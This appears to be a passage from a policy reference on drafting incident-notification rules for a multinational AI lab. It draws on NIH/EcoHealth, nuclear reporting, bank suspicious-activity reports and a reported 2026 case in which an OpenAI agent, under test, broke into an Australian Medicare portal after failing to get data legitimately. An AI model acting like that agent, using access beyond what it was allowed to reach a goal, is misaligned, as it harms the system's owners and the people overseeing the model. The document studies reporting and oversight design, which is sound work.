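EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, studied bat coronaviruses with money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and passed some of the work to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 NIH asked whether the research fell under a pause on funding for experiments that might make certain viruses more dangerous. EcoHealth thought the work was highly unlikely to produce a dangerous virus, but offered to stop immediately and inform NIH if an altered virus grew better than specified benchmarks. *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, reports that NIH accepted the offer and made it a condition of the grant. NIH (2021) later summarised the trigger as a "one log increase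 in growth", meaning a tenfold increase.

The dispute concerns an experiment on mice that had the human version of the receptor these viruses use to enter cells. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with an altered virus had become sicker than those infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had "failed to report this finding right away". In a letter quoted on the socialist news site WSWS (2021), EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, replied that it "did in fact comply with all reporting requirements". The Washington Examiner's *Peter Daszak denies EcoHealth violated NIH rules* adds that he blamed NIH's "misinterpretations". NIH said that the viruses in the study were genetically too distant from the virus that causes Covid-19 to have become it.

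| Disputed point | NIH's position | EcoHealth's position | What the HHS Office of Inspector General found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the virus meet the trigger? | Yes, according to the fifth-year report | No, NIH misread what the experiment showed | It did not judge the science |
| When did EcoHealth report the result? | In August 2021, in a report due in September 2019 | In its fourth-year report, on time in 2018; NIH's website then locked it out when it tried to submit the fifth-year report in July 2019 | It had no evidence of a full upload in 2019, but NIH did not chase the report for nearly two years |
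| Did the terms require immediate notice? | Yes | The amended award did not use the phrase "immediately notify", and NIH set no time limit | The June 2018 award did require immediate notice, but NIH never defined the process or the timeline |

EcoHealth also believed that its annual progress reports counted as immediate notification. A drafter can prevent that misunderstanding by setting the deadline in hours and stating that a periodic report does not count as notification.

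It is harder to establish what the researchers had measured. In its letter to Congress, NIH described a trigger based on viral growth but reported a finding about how sick the mice became, and the two need not go together. In *Letter to Dr. Lawrence Tabak* (2022), critics of the grant complain that EcoHealth's proposal had not specified how it would evaluate pathogenicity, the ability to cause disease.

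Even with a growth threshold, the result can depend on how growth is measured. Suppose an altered virus is thirty times as abundant as the original two days after infection, but only 1.6 times as abundant after four days. It would meet a tenfold trigger on day two but not on day four. A usable trigger has to specify the comparison virus, the tissue, the day and the counting method before the experiment begins.

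NIH asked EcoHealth for the laboratory notebooks and electronic files behind two figures in EcoHealth's reports, which might have settled the question. EcoHealth replied that the Wuhan institute had created and kept them. NIH (2022) pointed out that the grant terms also gave it a right of access to the institute's records. But the institute had stopped cooperating after the pandemic began, and the HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that the missing documents limited NIH's ability to assess EcoHealth's account. Member governments could face the same problem if a joint lab's partner institution held the only copy of a test log. The charter should require every partner to copy its raw results automatically to a store that the council controls.

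### Evasion and drift need different remedies

According to the programme manager's reported account, the cut in the helicopter order was deliberate evasion. The foam decision was mostly what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually accept events that are not supposed to happen. The public record does not establish evasion or normalization in EcoHealth's case, where the two sides may have understood an unclear condition differently.

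Signed statements, audits and penalties deter people who know they are hiding something, but have little effect on people who think an event is normal. Many of NASA's managers could have signed a negative confirmation in good faith, because they did not think the foam was dangerous. Preventing drift requires safeguards that work even when nobody is alarmed, such as a fixed written limit, a running count of similar events, and a yearly review of old classifications by someone who did not make them.

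These safeguards would not stop a director willing to falsify the count. But treating drift as fraud would also do harm, because staff would learn not to write down their doubts if the council punished managers for classifications that had seemed reasonable at the time.

An auditor can look for evasion by comparing how many cases fall just below and just above the reporting threshold. Suppose management must report any increase of 15 per cent or more in a training plan. Without manipulation, increases of 13 to 15 per cent should be about as common as increases of 15 to 17 per cent. If the council's auditor finds ten in the lower range and only one in the upper, a split at least that lopsided towards the lower range would occur by chance about one time in 170. The auditor can use this pattern to choose which decisions to examine, but it doesn't prove bad intent, because management may have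 cut back its plans to stay below the threshold.

### Eight rules for the charter

The table gives sample wording for eight rules and the problem each addresses best. Ambiguity means an honest disagreement about what a trigger covers.

| Rule | Sample wording | Best against |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen baselines | "The lab shall compare every change with both the current plan and the first plan the council approved. Only the council may replace the first plan, after it has received notice of the change." | Evasion, drift |
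| Measures fixed before the result | "Before a test begins, the lab shall send the council the quantity it will measure, the comparison, the time of measurement and the method of calculation." | Ambiguity, evasion |
| Presumption of reporting | "If any evaluator records a reasonable doubt about whether an event is reportable, management shall report it." | Ambiguity, drift |
| Related events counted together | "Management shall assess each event alone and together with all events in the past 90 days that share its model, cause or method." | Drift, evasion |
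| Early clock | "The 72 hours begin when any employee or contractor knew, or should have known from the reviews this charter requires, of facts that suggest a reportable event. Later repairs do not cancel the duty." | Evasion |
| Log of decisions not to notify | "Management shall record each decision not to notify on the day it makes it, with the evidence, the reasons and any dissent. The council's auditor may read every entry." | Evasion, drift |
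| Negative confirmation | "I have questioned the head of every team and read the log. I know of no event that is or may be reportable, except those listed below." | Evasion |
| Protected reporting by staff | "Any employee or contractor who reasonably believes that an event is reportable may tell the council's auditor directly. Nobody may penalise them for doing so." | Evasion, drift |

### What the rules cost and how management could game them

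Frozen baselines produce pointless notices once the lab has openly changed course, so the council needs the power to replace them. Management could game the rule by padding its first plan. First estimates for defence programmes tend to be too low instead. The Congressional Research Service notes that for some 30 years officials and analysts have blamed cost growth on unrealistically low initial estimates. A low estimate presumably makes a programme easier to approve. The council could create similar pressure against padding by using one plan both to set the lab's budget and to trigger notices. Management would then have to justify any padding when it asked for money.

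Fixing measures in advance slows exploratory research, because a researcher who is looking for unknown behaviour can't say beforehand how she will measure it. The charter could exempt exploratory work from this rule while keeping its results subject to the presumption of reporting. Management might also try a test informally and then register whichever measure gave the least alarming result. To prevent this, the lab's computers should log every run automatically, and the auditor should compare the logs with the registered tests.

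Under a presumption of reporting, governments will receive some notices they did not need. Management can defeat the presumption by making sure nobody records a doubt. The NIH institute that oversaw EcoHealth's grants told its staff to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding whether to refer risky virus research for further review. It referred none of EcoHealth's three grants for departmental review. The HHS Office of Inspector General took no position on whether it should have referred them, but recommended that NIH check whether staff were following the policy. The sample wording therefore ties the presumption to an evaluator's written doubt, which an auditor can find.

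Counting related events together requires someone to keep a register and decide which events share a cause. If that person reads "cause" too broadly, almost every fault in a model will be related to every other. Management could also avoid this count by describing similar events in different words, or by delaying one until the 90 days have passed. Combining cases can also hide a problem, as the aircraft carriers show, so the wording requires management to assess each event both alone and with the others.

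If the clock starts early, the lab will sometimes report an event before it understands it, and some of those reports will be wrong. Governments and management may also disagree, in hindsight, about what staff should have known. The Department of Defense has objected to earlier notices under the Nunn-McCurdy Act on similar grounds, arguing that early signs of a breach may be premature and that senior leaders may still be able to cut a programme's costs or scope. But 255 days or more can pass between a programme manager's first reasonable belief that a critical breach has occurred and the Secretary of Defense's decision to certify the programme. A lab with that much time could retrain a model and claim there was nothing left to report. Management could also look for problems less often, so the charter has to set the schedule for reviewing logs.

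The log of decisions not to notify takes staff time and creates a document that spies would like to steal. Management could keep important decisions out of the log by making them orally, or hide them among trivial entries. Suppose the log contains 400 decisions a year and four of them are wrong. An auditor who reads 40 at random has only about a 34 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong decision. Reading 200 raises the chance to 94 per cent but takes five times as long. An auditor would work more efficiently by reading every entry that came close to a threshold or records a dissent, plus a random sample of the rest.

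A director can sign a negative confirmation without thinking. A nervous director may instead list every minor fault. The more serious weakness is deliberate ignorance, because a director who avoids asking questions can truthfully sign that they know of nothing to report. The sample wording therefore requires the director to confirm that they have questioned every team. The head of each team could sign a similar statement to the director, so that nobody could blame a gap on someone else's silence.

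Protecting staff who report hidden results makes concealment less likely to succeed. In the invented hacking example, fourteen employees can use the model. If each of them independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting a hidden result, there is a 51 per cent chance that at least one will. If only three people know, the chance falls to 14 per cent. Management could therefore weaken the rule by restricting who sees test results, supposedly for security. The auditor should have to approve any new restriction on access to results that might be reportable.

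Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel that would have to resolve concerns as well as record them, with a surrogate to speak for anonymous employees. She also suggests extending American whistleblower law to cover employees who reasonably believe that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. One statute requires evidence of a "substantial and specific danger". A joint lab would probably need its own protections, because international organisations usually have immunity from national courts. The charter could let employees who suffer retaliation appeal to an independent tribunal with the power to reinstate them.

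Such a channel will produce some false alarms and perhaps some leaks. Anonymity also offers limited protection when only a few people could have written the report. Management could keep a complaint in the resolution process for months, so the charter should set a limit of, say, fourteen days, after which the auditor would send any unresolved concern and management's reply to every member government.

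## Do low thresholds and short deadlines inform governments or swamp them?

Several of these eight rules would increase the number of notices, because they require management to report doubts, minor related events and facts it has not yet confirmed. Supporters of low thresholds think the extra notices are worth having because few serious events go unreported, and the record of minor ones lets governments see when a small failure is the fifth of its kind. Opponents reply that officials have limited attention and may skim the notice that matters if nearly all the others turn out to be harmless. Short deadlines add to the number of harmless notices, since staff have less time to rule out innocent explanations before reporting.

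### A lab with 200 anomalies a year

Suppose a lab records 200 anomalies a year, such as odd test results and unexplained network traffic, and four of them are serious. Staff can't pick out the four at first sight, so the charter requires a notice whenever an anomaly looks bad enough. The comparison below rests on three invented assumptions:

- Under a high threshold, management reports half of the serious anomalies and 2 per cent of the harmless ones.
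- Under a low threshold, it reports 95 per cent of the serious anomalies and 30 per cent of the harmless ones.
- The lab has ten member governments, and each government's delegate spends two hours on every notice.

| Threshold | Notices a year | Serious events missed | Share of notices that are serious | Delegates' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 2 | 1 in 3 | 118 hours |
| Low | 63 | 0.2 | 1 in 16 | 1,252 hours |

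The low threshold catches 1.8 more serious events a year and takes about 1,130 more hours, or 630 hours for each extra event. Shared among ten governments, that is 63 hours each, less than two weeks of one official's time. Governments that had paid billions for a lab would probably consider this a small burden.

However, the calculation assumes delegates read the sixtieth notice as carefully as the first. Suppose they recognise the danger in 90 per cent of serious notices under the high threshold, and so respond to 1.8 serious events a year. Under the low threshold, they would respond to as many if they recognised the danger in only 47 per cent. Fatigue would therefore have to cut their recognition rate almost in half before the high threshold became the better choice.

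The result is more sensitive to how well staff can tell serious anomalies from harmless ones. If catching 95 per cent of the serious ones meant reporting 80 per cent of the harmless ones, the lab would send 161 notices a year, about three a week. A lab that reported every result outside a narrow forecast band could easily reach that number.

### When heavy penalties make notices uninformative

If management faces a severe penalty for failing to give a required notice, it may protect itself by reporting events well below the threshold the governments set. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, analysed this problem in American banks' reports of possible money laundering.

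In his model, a bank can pay to examine a transaction, which gives an imperfect signal of whether it is criminal. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government uses the reports to decide how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves money laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

When the fine is small, the bank saves money by not examining transactions. With a moderate fine, it examines them and reports the suspicious ones. With a very large fine, it also reports transactions that look innocent, because any of them might turn out to be criminal. Once the bank reports everything, a report no longer helps the government choose what to investigate, and the expected number of prosecutions is the same as if the bank had reported nothing.

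The lab with 200 anomalies can illustrate the model. Four of the 200 are serious, which gives the 2 per cent rate used below, and the other values are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of anomalies that are serious | 2% |
| δ | Accuracy of a first examination | 90% |
| p | Share of anomalies that look serious after examination | 11.6% |
| β | Chance that an anomaly that looks harmless is serious | 0.23% |
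| I | Chance that governments discover a serious event that management did not report | 20% |
| m | Cost of examining an anomaly | 1 working day |
| c | Cost of sending a notice | 1 working day |

If the penalty is also measured in working days, management will examine anomalies only if the penalty is at least

(pc + m) / (αδI) ≈ 310 days

and will report every anomaly once the penalty exceeds

c / (βI) ≈ 2,210 days.

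Between these limits, it reports only what looks serious. Now suppose that software drafts the notices and cuts the cost of each one to a tenth of a day. The lower limit falls slightly, to 281 days, but the upper limit falls to 221. No penalty can then make management both examine its anomalies and report selectively. (Takáts lets the government choose I, which this example holds fixed.)

He therefore recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, which the government could return to the banking industry as a whole. He also suggests that supervisors promise banks with good reporting records a period without fines. He concludes that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. The government would investigate serious harm more vigorously anyway, which already makes failing to report riskier for the bank.

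A joint lab would not need to charge a fee to discourage pointless notices if management had to explain in every notice what it has done and what remains unknown, because writing that takes enough work. The model also assumes that the bank's report is so brief that the government learns little more than that the bank filed one, and that nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew. Neither assumption fits a lab well, because a lab's notice can include the score and the forecast, and an auditor can check both against the logs. The council could therefore punish concealment heavily and still keep the safe harbour for honest errors.

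### What happened to bank reports

Takáts compared the model with American data up to 2004. FinCEN is the US Treasury agency that collects the reports, and its fines for failing to file them rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 44,500 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that institutions seemed to be filing reports to avoid scrutiny, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious."

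These figures fit the model but are weak evidence for it. Prosecutors may have changed their priorities after the attacks of September 2001, and Takáts describes the evidence as scattered. He also has to assume that money laundering stayed roughly constant, which is hard to verify because laundering is secret.

Italian evidence is less discouraging. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared changes in reporting at banks that the authorities had inspected with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities intervened afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is a better test than a national trend because it separates the effect of inspections from changes that affected every bank, and it considers the quality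 of the reports. It shows that closer supervision need not bury the useful reports, though it doesn't refute the model, since pressure on Italian banks may have stayed within the useful range.

### Nuclear notices within one, four or eight hours

American nuclear plants have had much shorter deadlines than the four business days of Form 8-K. In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began requiring operators to report twelve types of event within an hour. It amended the rule in 1983, 1992 and 2000, removing several types of event and allowing more time for less urgent ones. The table gives examples from the current rule in eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. The frequencies exclude declared emergencies and are sums of 2000–2022 averages from the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*.

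| Deadline | Examples | Notices per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | A declared emergency; an authorised departure from the plant's technical specifications | 0.005 |
| Four hours | A shutdown that the technical specifications require; a planned news release about a safety event | 1.2 |
| Eight hours | Serious damage to a safety barrier; a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working; a major loss of emergency communications | 2.4 |

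The total is about 3.6 notices per reactor per year, or roughly 340 a year for a fleet of 94 reactors, though events that met two criteria may be counted twice. From 2017 to 2022, the average was 2.3 per reactor per year, or about 220 a year for the same fleet. Other licensees, such as fuel plants and research reactors, also send notices. PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* gives an official estimate of 563 notices a year from all licensees.

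The NRC receives several times as many notices as the invented lab would send under its low threshold. It can cope because trained officers in a permanent operations centre take the calls and decide whom to alert, while the delegates in the example had no such staff.

Even so, in 2018 the nuclear industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, asked NRC to abolish all non-emergency notices, arguing that they "distract key plant staff when they are addressing events". Magnuson replied in a public comment that if this were true, NRC should check whether plants could report a real emergency without the same distraction.

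The time operators spend on each notice is unclear. NRC's analysis lists 100 hours of plant staff's time for each notice the NRC would eliminate, but the savings it calculates imply only about eight hours.

*Proposed Rule* (Furstenau, 2024) presents a compromise from NRC's staff that would remove six reporting criteria, which account for about 70 per cent of the notices in the table. NRC would still learn of most of these events from the inspectors it stations at plants and from written reports. One employee formally objected that the change would make NRC less open, reduce its awareness of events and shift work to the inspectors. Another wanted to keep four of the criteria and consider longer deadlines for three of them. The rule still contained all six criteria in July 2026.

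The staff's argument depends on the NRC having other sources of information. The member governments of a joint lab without a resident evaluator would have no equivalent sources, so they would lose more by raising the threshold.

### Would a right to retract make early notice safer?

A nuclear operator that reports an event and later decides it was not reportable can retract the notice by telephone, but must explain why. The NRC sets no time limit in its guidance, but expects a retraction soon after engineers or managers finish their review. The database keeps both the notice and the retraction.

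In October 2009, the operator of Three Mile Island reported that three safety relief valves had not opened as they were set to do, and later withdrew the report. A retraction means only that the operator no longer classes what happened as a reportable event. *Valve malfunction called "event," then not called "event"*, from the campaign group TMIA, points out that it does not mean that nothing happened.

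Operators seem to send notices before they are sure. NRC expects that with longer deadlines they would use some of the extra time to rule out events that they now report and then retract. Its analysis includes retracted notices in the counts but does not give their share. NRC does report that retraction rates have fallen for the criteria it would remove, and it expects operators to keep improving. The falling rates could mean that operators judge events better or that they wait longer before reporting.

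This is limited evidence that the right to retract reduces the fear of reporting early, because nuclear operators also have a legal duty to report and inspectors on site who may notice if they don't. The right to retract also protects a director only from being held to a mistaken report. If the council stops a training run for three weeks because of an alert, a retraction in the second week can't restore the lost time. To make early notice less disruptive, the council could agree to respond to unconfirmed alerts with questions, unless the possible harm is both severe and imminent.

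Management could also retract a notice to hide an awkward event. NRC's guidance includes a case in which the operator's reasons for withdrawing a report were inadequate. In a joint lab, an outside evaluator should have to agree to each retraction, and the governments should keep the original notice.

### Staged notice

Much of the argument over deadlines assumes that a notice must be both fast and complete. Nuclear operators instead report in stages. After the first call, they must immediately report any worsening of the event, the results of their assessments and any plant behaviour they do not understand. For most types of event, a written report follows within 60 days of discovery. A joint lab could use a similar sequence:

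| Stage | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 hours | The type of event, the model involved and whether the event is continuing |
| Notice | 72 hours | The known facts, what management has done and what remains unknown |
| Analysis | 6 weeks | The cause, any similar past events and the changes management has made |

Suppose staff can rule out fewer innocent explanations in eight hours than in 72, so the low threshold produces twice as many harmless alerts, 118 a year instead of 59. Management retracts half of them before the 72-hour notice is due. If each delegate needs five minutes to read an alert, the ten delegates together spend about 100 hours a year reading all the alerts. In return, governments hear of each reported serious event up to 64 hours sooner.

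Alerts this short would take little effort to send, which in Takáts's model encourages management to report everything. The later stages counteract this by requiring management to write either a full notice or a reasoned retraction after every alert.

Staging largely settles the dispute between speed and accuracy. It doesn't settle which events deserve an alert or when the clock starts.

### Severity tiers

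Sorting notices into tiers by severity can reduce the number that delegates must read closely. Nuclear plants use four classes of emergency: an unusual event, an alert, a site area emergency and a general emergency. An operator that declares an emergency must state its class, so the NRC can tell immediately how serious the operator thinks it is.

The invented lab could divide its 63 notices into two tiers. Suppose the upper tier holds 15 notices, covering 90 per cent of the serious events that management reports and 20 per cent of the harmless ones. If each delegate spends two hours on each upper-tier notice and ten minutes on each of the other 48, the delegates' total time falls from 1,252 hours to about 380. But roughly once every two and a half years, a serious event would land in the lower tier, where a delegate might overlook it.

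Tiers also make governments less likely to start ignoring notices after false alarms, because each notice shows how worried management is. But someone still has to choose the tier. If the charter punishes management only for rating an event too low, management will put everything in the upper tier. If every upper-tier notice leads to an emergency session, management will prefer the lower one. The disagreement about who classifies events therefore continues as one about tiers, though an error matters less because governments receive the notice either way.

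The charter can limit this by assigning listed events to a tier in advance and letting the evaluator raise any other notice to the upper tier. It should also cover late corrections. NRC's guidance accepts a report made within one hour of the operator discovering that it put a past event in the wrong emergency class, even if the danger has passed.

Even with tiers and stages, governments must still decide which events are too minor for management to report at all. They could start with a low threshold and adjust it with experience, much as the NRC shortened its original list. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends that policymakers be able to revise AI thresholds over time and replace the underlying measures if necessary.

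The shuttle's foam losses showed, however, that a run of harmless events is a poor reason to delete an entry. The council could instead move the entry to a monthly list, which would save delegates' time and preserve the record.

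## Who receives a notice, and who may see it

A notice is useless until it reaches someone who can act on it, even if it meets every threshold and deadline. In September 2026, a warning from OpenAI took nine days to get from an Australian agency's public inbox to the Prime Minister's office.

### How OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked an unreleased agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a web portal for figures on the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

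Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The table also uses Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* for the later steps.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | – |
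| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after a review of past test and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public | 29 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox | 1 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency | 4 |
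| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute have all heard | 4 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 5 |

OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for the first 54 days, so only an earlier search of its logs could have shortened that period. It spent the next 29 days checking what had happened. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he added that it had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information".

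A 72-hour deadline from discovery would have brought OpenAI's email forward to 15 August. If the message had gone to the same inbox and moved at the same speed, the company would have met its deadline, but the Prime Minister's office would not have heard until 24 August, nine days later.

The wording of the email probably slowed it too. It described a "security vulnerability" and said a model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. Security staff treated it like any tip about a flaw and spent several days confirming that the flaw was real. A message headed "our AI agent broke into your system in June" might have reached a senior official the same day.

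Contact between leaders did not make up for the poor channel. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had known of the breach for weeks by then, but it is unclear whether Altman had.

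### A named recipient can also fail

A similar failure had occurred in Australia a year earlier, although the government had specified the address. Muzaffar (2025), in *Australia’s telecom company sent outage alerts to wrong emails*, reports that the telecoms company Optus emailed the communications department on 18 September 2025 about a fault affecting emergency calls. Optus used an address that the department had retired a week before, and nobody read the message for more than a day. The department had told companies about the change in August, and Optus had already used the new address for other incidents.

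The message was also badly out of date. It said that the fault had affected ten calls and that Optus had fixed it, but more than 600 calls had failed over 13 hours, and three people died. Anyone who read it promptly would have learned of the outage but not its scale, so recipients need a way to ask questions.

The sample trigger at the start of this reference named one official in each member government. That official may be asleep, on leave or in a new job. A better clause would name a duty office with staff at all hours, and a second contact in a different ministry. It would also require an acknowledgement from a person:

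> "The lab shall send each notice to the duty office of every member government. If an office does not acknowledge the notice within one hour, the lab shall telephone the second contact. Each member government shall keep its contacts current, and the lab shall test them every month."

Governments are responsible for keeping their contacts current, because the lab can't know when a ministry changes its email addresses. Management should not be in breach if it followed the contact list and nobody answered, but it should record each attempt.

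### What Australia has done since

Albanese commissioned a rapid review by government agencies in September, and on 10 November he accepted all 18 of its recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the two most relevant to reporting. Recommendation 3 is for the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would include misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. Recommendation 4 is to explore ways of encouraging timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for those who disclose them.

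Neither recommendation creates a duty or sets a start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. The government has announced plans that go further. It plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and intends to introduce legislation in 2027. Albanese also said that national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would mandate a proper way to notify. That would address the inbox problem directly, but HeadTopics notes that the length of the reporting period remains unclear.

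Another recommendation is that officials consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. The offence would give companies another reason to fear reporting candidly, so officials need to draft it together with the legal protection in Recommendation 4. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Anthropic said it would already notify the Australian authorities within days if it detected misaligned activity.

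The government has not published the review itself, so outsiders can't tell how far the reviewers blamed the agency's handling of the email as well as OpenAI's delay.

### CRITIC, a channel built for speed

The United States faced a similar problem with urgent intelligence. In autumn 1957, officials studied how reports about a crisis between Turkey and Syria, and certain signs of Soviet military activity, had travelled through the government. CIA's *Notes on Critic System* recounts that staff had handled many critically important items as routine traffic. Such messages often took more than a day to reach the White House.

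The remedy was CRITIC, the emergency message system that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends as a model for AI. President Eisenhower approved it in August 1958, with a target of delivering each message within ten minutes of someone recognising that it met the agreed criteria. No existing network could do this. According to NSA's *Did Anyone Tell the President*, the fastest possible handling in 1953 had taken at least five or six hours from the interception of a signal. The designers set the target first and then built the network to meet it, which was due to be fully operational in 1961. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that even in its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time to less than an hour.

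Several features of the CRITIC system could have helped Services Australia. Officials agreed beforehand which kinds of news qualified, so a clerk did not have to judge whether a message was important. CRITIC messages also took precedence over all other traffic, and a single agency transmitted them.

However, the ten-minute target, like the Form 8-K deadline, did not make analysts recognize a report's significance any sooner.

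CRITIC also served a single government. A joint lab might have to reach ten governments that use different secure networks and do not trust one another's equipment. The lab could install its own terminal in each duty office and have the council's secretariat transmit the messages. If management transmitted them, it could delay a message from a worried researcher without anyone outside the lab knowing that the message existed.

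### Why a notice is itself valuable

CRITIC's recipients were on the same side, but members of a joint lab may be rivals, most obviously if the United States and China both belong to it. One member can then exploit a notice meant to warn another.

Suppose the hypothetical model that broke into eight simulated power stations exploited flaws in control equipment that six of the ten member countries use. Each of the six needs to know which equipment to protect, but that information also shows it where the other five are vulnerable. Members would also learn from the notice that an AI model can now carry out such attacks, which could lead one of them to try to replicate this domestically or steal the model's weights.

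The lab can reduce this danger by splitting the notice in two. The main part would go to every member and state what the model can do, which equipment is at risk and how to protect it for now, for instance by disconnecting it from the internet. The lab would send a technical annex explaining how the attack works to the equipment's manufacturer, which has to repair the flaw. One cleared specialist from each member could also read the annex at the lab, but could not take a copy.

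The risk of a leak also rises with the number of readers inside each government. If each reader independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking a notice, the chance of at least one leak among n readers is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| Who reads the notice | Readers | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| One official in each of ten governments | 10 | 5% |
| Twenty officials in the host government only | 20 | 10% |
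| Twenty officials in each of ten governments | 200 | 63% |

On these figures, telling one person in every capital is safer than telling twenty people in one capital. But the calculation covers only careless or disloyal individuals. A government could also decide to exploit what it has learned, and it would need only one reader to do so.

Domestic law may also require a government to disclose a notice. The Australian emails became public because a senator asked for them. They show that government staff worried about whether OpenAI would announce the breach before the Australian government was ready. A joint lab's members should agree in the treaty who may publish a notice and when. Members with strong disclosure laws may have to pass an exemption before they join.

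### All members at once, a small group, or the host first

The order in which governments receive a notice can matter as much as its content. Drafters have three main options.

| Order | Advantage | Main danger | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members simultaneously | No government gets a head start | If a member government caused the event, the notice warns it | Most events |
| A small cleared group first | Fewer people can leak or misuse the notice | The group may lack the expertise or authority to act | Events in which a member government is a suspect |
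| The host state first | The host can send police or shut off power and networks | The host can protect itself, or exploit the news, before the others know | Physical emergencies at the site |

Notifying the host first would be the most convenient option for management, which will know local officials and depend on them for security, but the hardest for the other members to accept. If the host learned about the power-station flaws 48 hours early, it could protect its own grid while remaining able to attack the grids of five others. Even if it did not exploit the head start, the others could not verify that. Early notice would also add to the advantages that Forethought's draft treaty already gives the United States.

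The host does not need notice before the other members to fulfill its practical role. If a fire or an armed intruder threatens the building, management can call the local emergency services and tell them what they need to know to respond. The charter could require management to send every member, within an hour, a record of what it told the host.

Simultaneous notice is therefore the best default, but it has one serious flaw. Suppose an employee seconded from a member government seems to have copied part of a model's weights. If the lab notified all ten governments, the suspected government would learn that the lab was watching, and the employee might leave the country that evening. A restricted notice makes sense in that case.

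### What happened when Congress restricted its own notices

American intelligence law has long provided for restricted notice. The president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that are only anticipated. The president normally informs both committees before any covert action, an operation in which the United States hides its role.

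In extraordinary circumstances that affect vital national interests, the president can limit notice to eight people, known as the Gang of Eight. They are the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee.

A small group of this kind can keep a secret but may be unable to act on it. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a restricted briefing on a secret surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate the programme because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer. A head of government who received a notice about a model's behaviour and could not show it to a computer scientist would have much the same problem. Any cleared group at a joint lab should therefore include technical experts as well as politicians.

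A restricted channel also does not guarantee that anyone will use it. In June 2009 CIA director Leon Panetta learned of a programme, begun after the attacks of September 2001, that had explored sending teams to kill or capture al-Qaeda leaders. The CIA had never told the congressional intelligence committees about it. Panetta ended the programme and briefed both committees the next day. Press reports said that Vice President Dick Cheney had directed the agency to keep it from Congress.

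Several Democrats argued that the CIA had broken its duty to inform. The agency's defenders replied that the programme had never become fully operational, so there had been nothing to report. Both sides could point to the statute, which covers anticipated activities but only "significant" ones. They disagreed about how to classify the programme, and secrecy delayed that dispute by almost eight years.

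Congress tightened the rules in 2010. A president who limits notice of a covert action must now give written reasons and tell the other committee members that a restricted notice exists, with a general description of its subject. Within 180 days, the president must either open the notice to the whole committee or explain why it has to stay restricted. A joint lab could copy these rules, but 180 days would be far too long because a model might be trained and in use by then.

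The comparison with Congress is limited because legislators and the president serve the same country, and a leak to a rival party is less dangerous than a leak to a rival state. Restricting notices is therefore more tempting at a joint lab, but excluding a government is also more damaging because that government may suspect the others of preparing to use the secret against it.

### The case for letting management wait

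Management would have several reasons to want the power to delay a notice. The facts may be incomplete, which was OpenAI's explanation in the Medicare case. A notice may expose a flaw before anyone has repaired it, or alert a thief. If a notice leaked during a delicate operation, such as moving the weights to a safer site, it could cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

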